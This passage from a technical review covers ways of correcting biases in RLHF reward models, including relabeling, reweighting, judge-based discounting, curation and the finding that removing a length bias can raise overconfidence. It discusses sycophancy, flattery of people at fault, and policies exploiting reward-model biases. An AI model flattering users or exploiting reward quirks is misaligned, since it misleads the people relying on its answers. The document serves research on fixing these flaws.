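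| Training labels | Shorter chosen | Longer chosen | Less sycophantic chosen | More sycophantic chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With added bias | 49.9 | 44.9 | 55.6 | 74.0 |
| Suspect labels reversed, as many as were added | 59.4 | 40.8 | 62.0 | 69.3 |
| Suspect labels reversed, 1.5 times as many | 64.1 | 38.1 | 71.9 | 68.0 |
| Original labels | 58.5 | 41.8 | 62.6 | 74.0 |

Accuracy rose much more on pairs where the shorter response was chosen than it did overall. Across all 6,121 validation pairs, the length figures imply an overall accuracy of 47% with the added bias, 49% after the largest correction and 49% with the original labels. None of these reward models did better than chance, which is surprising for HH-RLHF and makes the length results hard to interpret. The sycophancy results are more encouraging, with overall accuracy rising from 64% to 70%, though on only 321 pairs. In both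 tests, the researchers chose which labels to reverse based on those labels' effect on the same pairs that show the largest gains.

Influence functions might also help correct the labeler. In a simulation with HelpSteer2, an expert and a non-expert gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The expert labeled 432 pairs and the non-expert 8,218. Adjusting the non-expert's weights with influence scores raised agreement with the expert by about 16 points, from 73%. The simulation assumed that both saw the same qualities in each response and differed only in how they weighted them.

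### Trusting labels less when they look biased

A developer who knows which biases to expect can have a separate model look for them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each pair its own rationality parameter b, which describes how closely the labeler's choice follows their real preference:

loss = −log σ(b·m), with b = σ(k(θ − D))

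D is a judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The settings θ and k set where b starts to fall as D rises, and how steeply. A label that looks unbiased gets a b near 1, while one that looks biased gets a b near 0 and loses most of its influence on training.

This can overturn a majority. Suppose three out of four labels favor a biased answer, and the judge gives these labels a b of 0.05 and the others 0.95. Ordinary training would give the correct answer a probability of 25%. With the adjusted loss, the margin settles at about 2.5 in favor of the correct answer, which corresponds to a probability of 92% under the Bradley–Terry model.

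The experiments used questions that people often get wrong in known ways. In a classic example, most people judge a socially engaged woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues paired each correct answer with a biased one and controlled how often the label favored the biased answer. They trained reward models and then language models based on Mistral-7B. The table shows how often the language model answered correctly on 2,900 test questions from CogBias, a dataset covering 29 of these biases. Before training, it answered 42.4% correctly.

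| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed b = 1 | b set for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

When biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one, ordinary training almost eliminated correct answers. Lowering b equally for all pairs or setting it at random did not help, so the benefit came from distinguishing between pairs.

The improvement therefore depended on the judge, which identified the more biased response in 82% of pairs after calibration on 20 annotated examples per type of bias. The method improved on ordinary training by more than 80 points on the 21 types where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most 1 point on the four where it was below 55%. Training on the judge's choices alone would have raised the share of correct labels from 25% to 82%, and might have worked equally well. The published baselines use fixed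 or random values of b, so they do not show whether it would. Real preference pairs also rarely consist of one correct answer and one textbook fallacy.

### Reweighting pairs to change a benchmark result

A developer can also choose a benchmark that exposes a bias, instead of naming the bias for a judge to find. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, which has versions of each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons and the less elaborate style in "hard" ones. A reward model that relies on length and formatting therefore does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

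The researchers measured each training pair's susceptibility, which is how the expected loss on each part of the benchmark would change if the pair were given more weight. They sampled many slightly different versions of a trained reward model and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on the benchmark. If versions that fit a pair unusually well tend to do badly on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should raise the loss on those comparisons. Influence functions estimate a similar quantity using gradients and curvature instead of sampled models.

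They then set a target of higher loss on easy comparisons and lower loss on hard ones, and solved for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should achieve it. If a pair's weight came out negative, they reversed its label. They applied this to a Gemma 2 9B reward model and 74,508 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference. One version used a single target for each difficulty level, and the other used separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

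| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| One target per difficulty level | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Separate targets by domain | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The single target raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 14 points and lowered it on easy ones by the same amount. The reward model relied less on style but did not become more accurate overall. The separate targets raised RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the score on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points. Neither benchmark is a fully independent test, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets.

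As a side effect, the single target lowered accuracy on easy comparisons by 44 points for safety prompts that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the labeler had rejected a short refusal in favor of a helpful answer at least twice as long. The labeler had a good reason to prefer the longer answer, but the method treated it as part of the length bias. It gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the full dataset, and reversed 27% of their labels. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points without weakening the improvement on hard comparisons. With separate targets, the drop was under 2 points.

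Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. The weights can be reused within a model family. With the single target, they raised hard accuracy by 16 points on Gemma 2 2B and 14 on the 27B version, but by only about 3 on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Large-scale curation by people and models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the ordinary loss and focused on the data. They collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels under a detailed protocol, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. Language models labeled a larger set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

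The process ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then searched for new pairs similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. They retrieved eight similar pairs when the reward model gave the human label a probability of 50% or less, and two when it gave 75%. Small-loss selection discards pairs whose labels disagree with a model's predictions, whereas this procedure uses them to decide where more labels are needed.

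The second stage scaled up without further human checks. It kept a pair without relabeling it if the best reward model from the first stage was confident enough in the label. This brings back some risk of self-confirmation, because a bias that survived the first stage could pass unnoticed into millions of pairs. The earlier human corrections make that less likely.

On RM-Bench, the resulting reward model based on Qwen3-8B scored 82.6%, compared with 64.7% for the team's earlier 8-billion-parameter model and 75.4% for the best other conventional reward model compared, which has 70 billion parameters. A new model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 74.4%. Some generative reward models, which write out a judgment, scored about as well as the new Qwen3-8B model, but they have 32 to 70 billion parameters. Part of the gain may come from newer base models and the amount of data, although Liu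 and colleagues report that in their ablations the quality of curation contributed as well as its scale. They also compared several reward models built on Gemma-2-27B and found that none of the variants with modified losses beat the original on average, but they caution that this may not hold for other models.

Curation has not removed every bias. Wang and colleagues cite tests that still found preferences related to length, sycophancy and expressions of uncertainty among five reward models, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

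### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They used it to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token in a response. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the largest penalty, averaged over four runs.

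| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

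For example, suppose a reward gives 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of expressed confidence. Longer answers contain more hedging, so the two features have a correlation of −0.5. If both are normally distributed and β = 1, optimization shifts each feature's average by its own reward plus the correlation times the other feature's reward.

| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
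|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.75 | 0 |
| Length removed | −0.25 | +0.50 |

The reward for confidence was there from the start, but the pressure toward longer, more hedged answers had hidden its effect.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or harms quality, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. This is because the outcome depends on which language model the developer then trains, and the fixed set contains no information about that model. They recommend optimizing at least two language models against the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers. They also reviewed 30 published works on bias mitigation, and none reported enough to establish that a bias had been removed rather than shifted.

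This limits what experiments with repaired reward models have shown so far. Min and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed pairs, so their results don't show what a language model trained with those reward models would learn. Horter and colleagues did train language models, but mainly checked whether the models chose correct answers to questions about the targeted biases. Relabeling or reweighting pairs might have milder side effects than changing the reward directly, as Lamparth and colleagues did, but the same mechanism could still apply because pairs that differ in length usually differ in other ways too.

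### Who decides what counts as a bias

Each of these methods needs someone to decide which preferences are mistakes, even when the search for biases is automated. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose reasons for a reward model's choices without a preset list. They tested each reason by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, both scores changed in the expected direction for 48% of the trained model's reasons, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Such tests can show that a reward model favors a feature, but not that favoring it is a mistake. To build training data against biases, He and colleagues kept the features that "appear unrelated to substantive response quality", a choice that depends on a judgment about what quality means.

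Length is a difficult case because the longer answer is sometimes better, as when the alternative is an unnecessary refusal. Longer answers can also be more candid. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because disagreement takes more explaining. Penalizing length could therefore favor flattery, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy when they tested a length penalty.

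Sycophancy about facts is easier to define, since anyone can check whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model reinterpret what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They defend their method by saying it targets errors that psychologists have documented over decades, such as the mistake about the bank teller. No such evidence shows that preferring a detailed answer or a warm tone is an error, so if a developer discounts those labels, the model learns the developer's taste instead of the labelers'.
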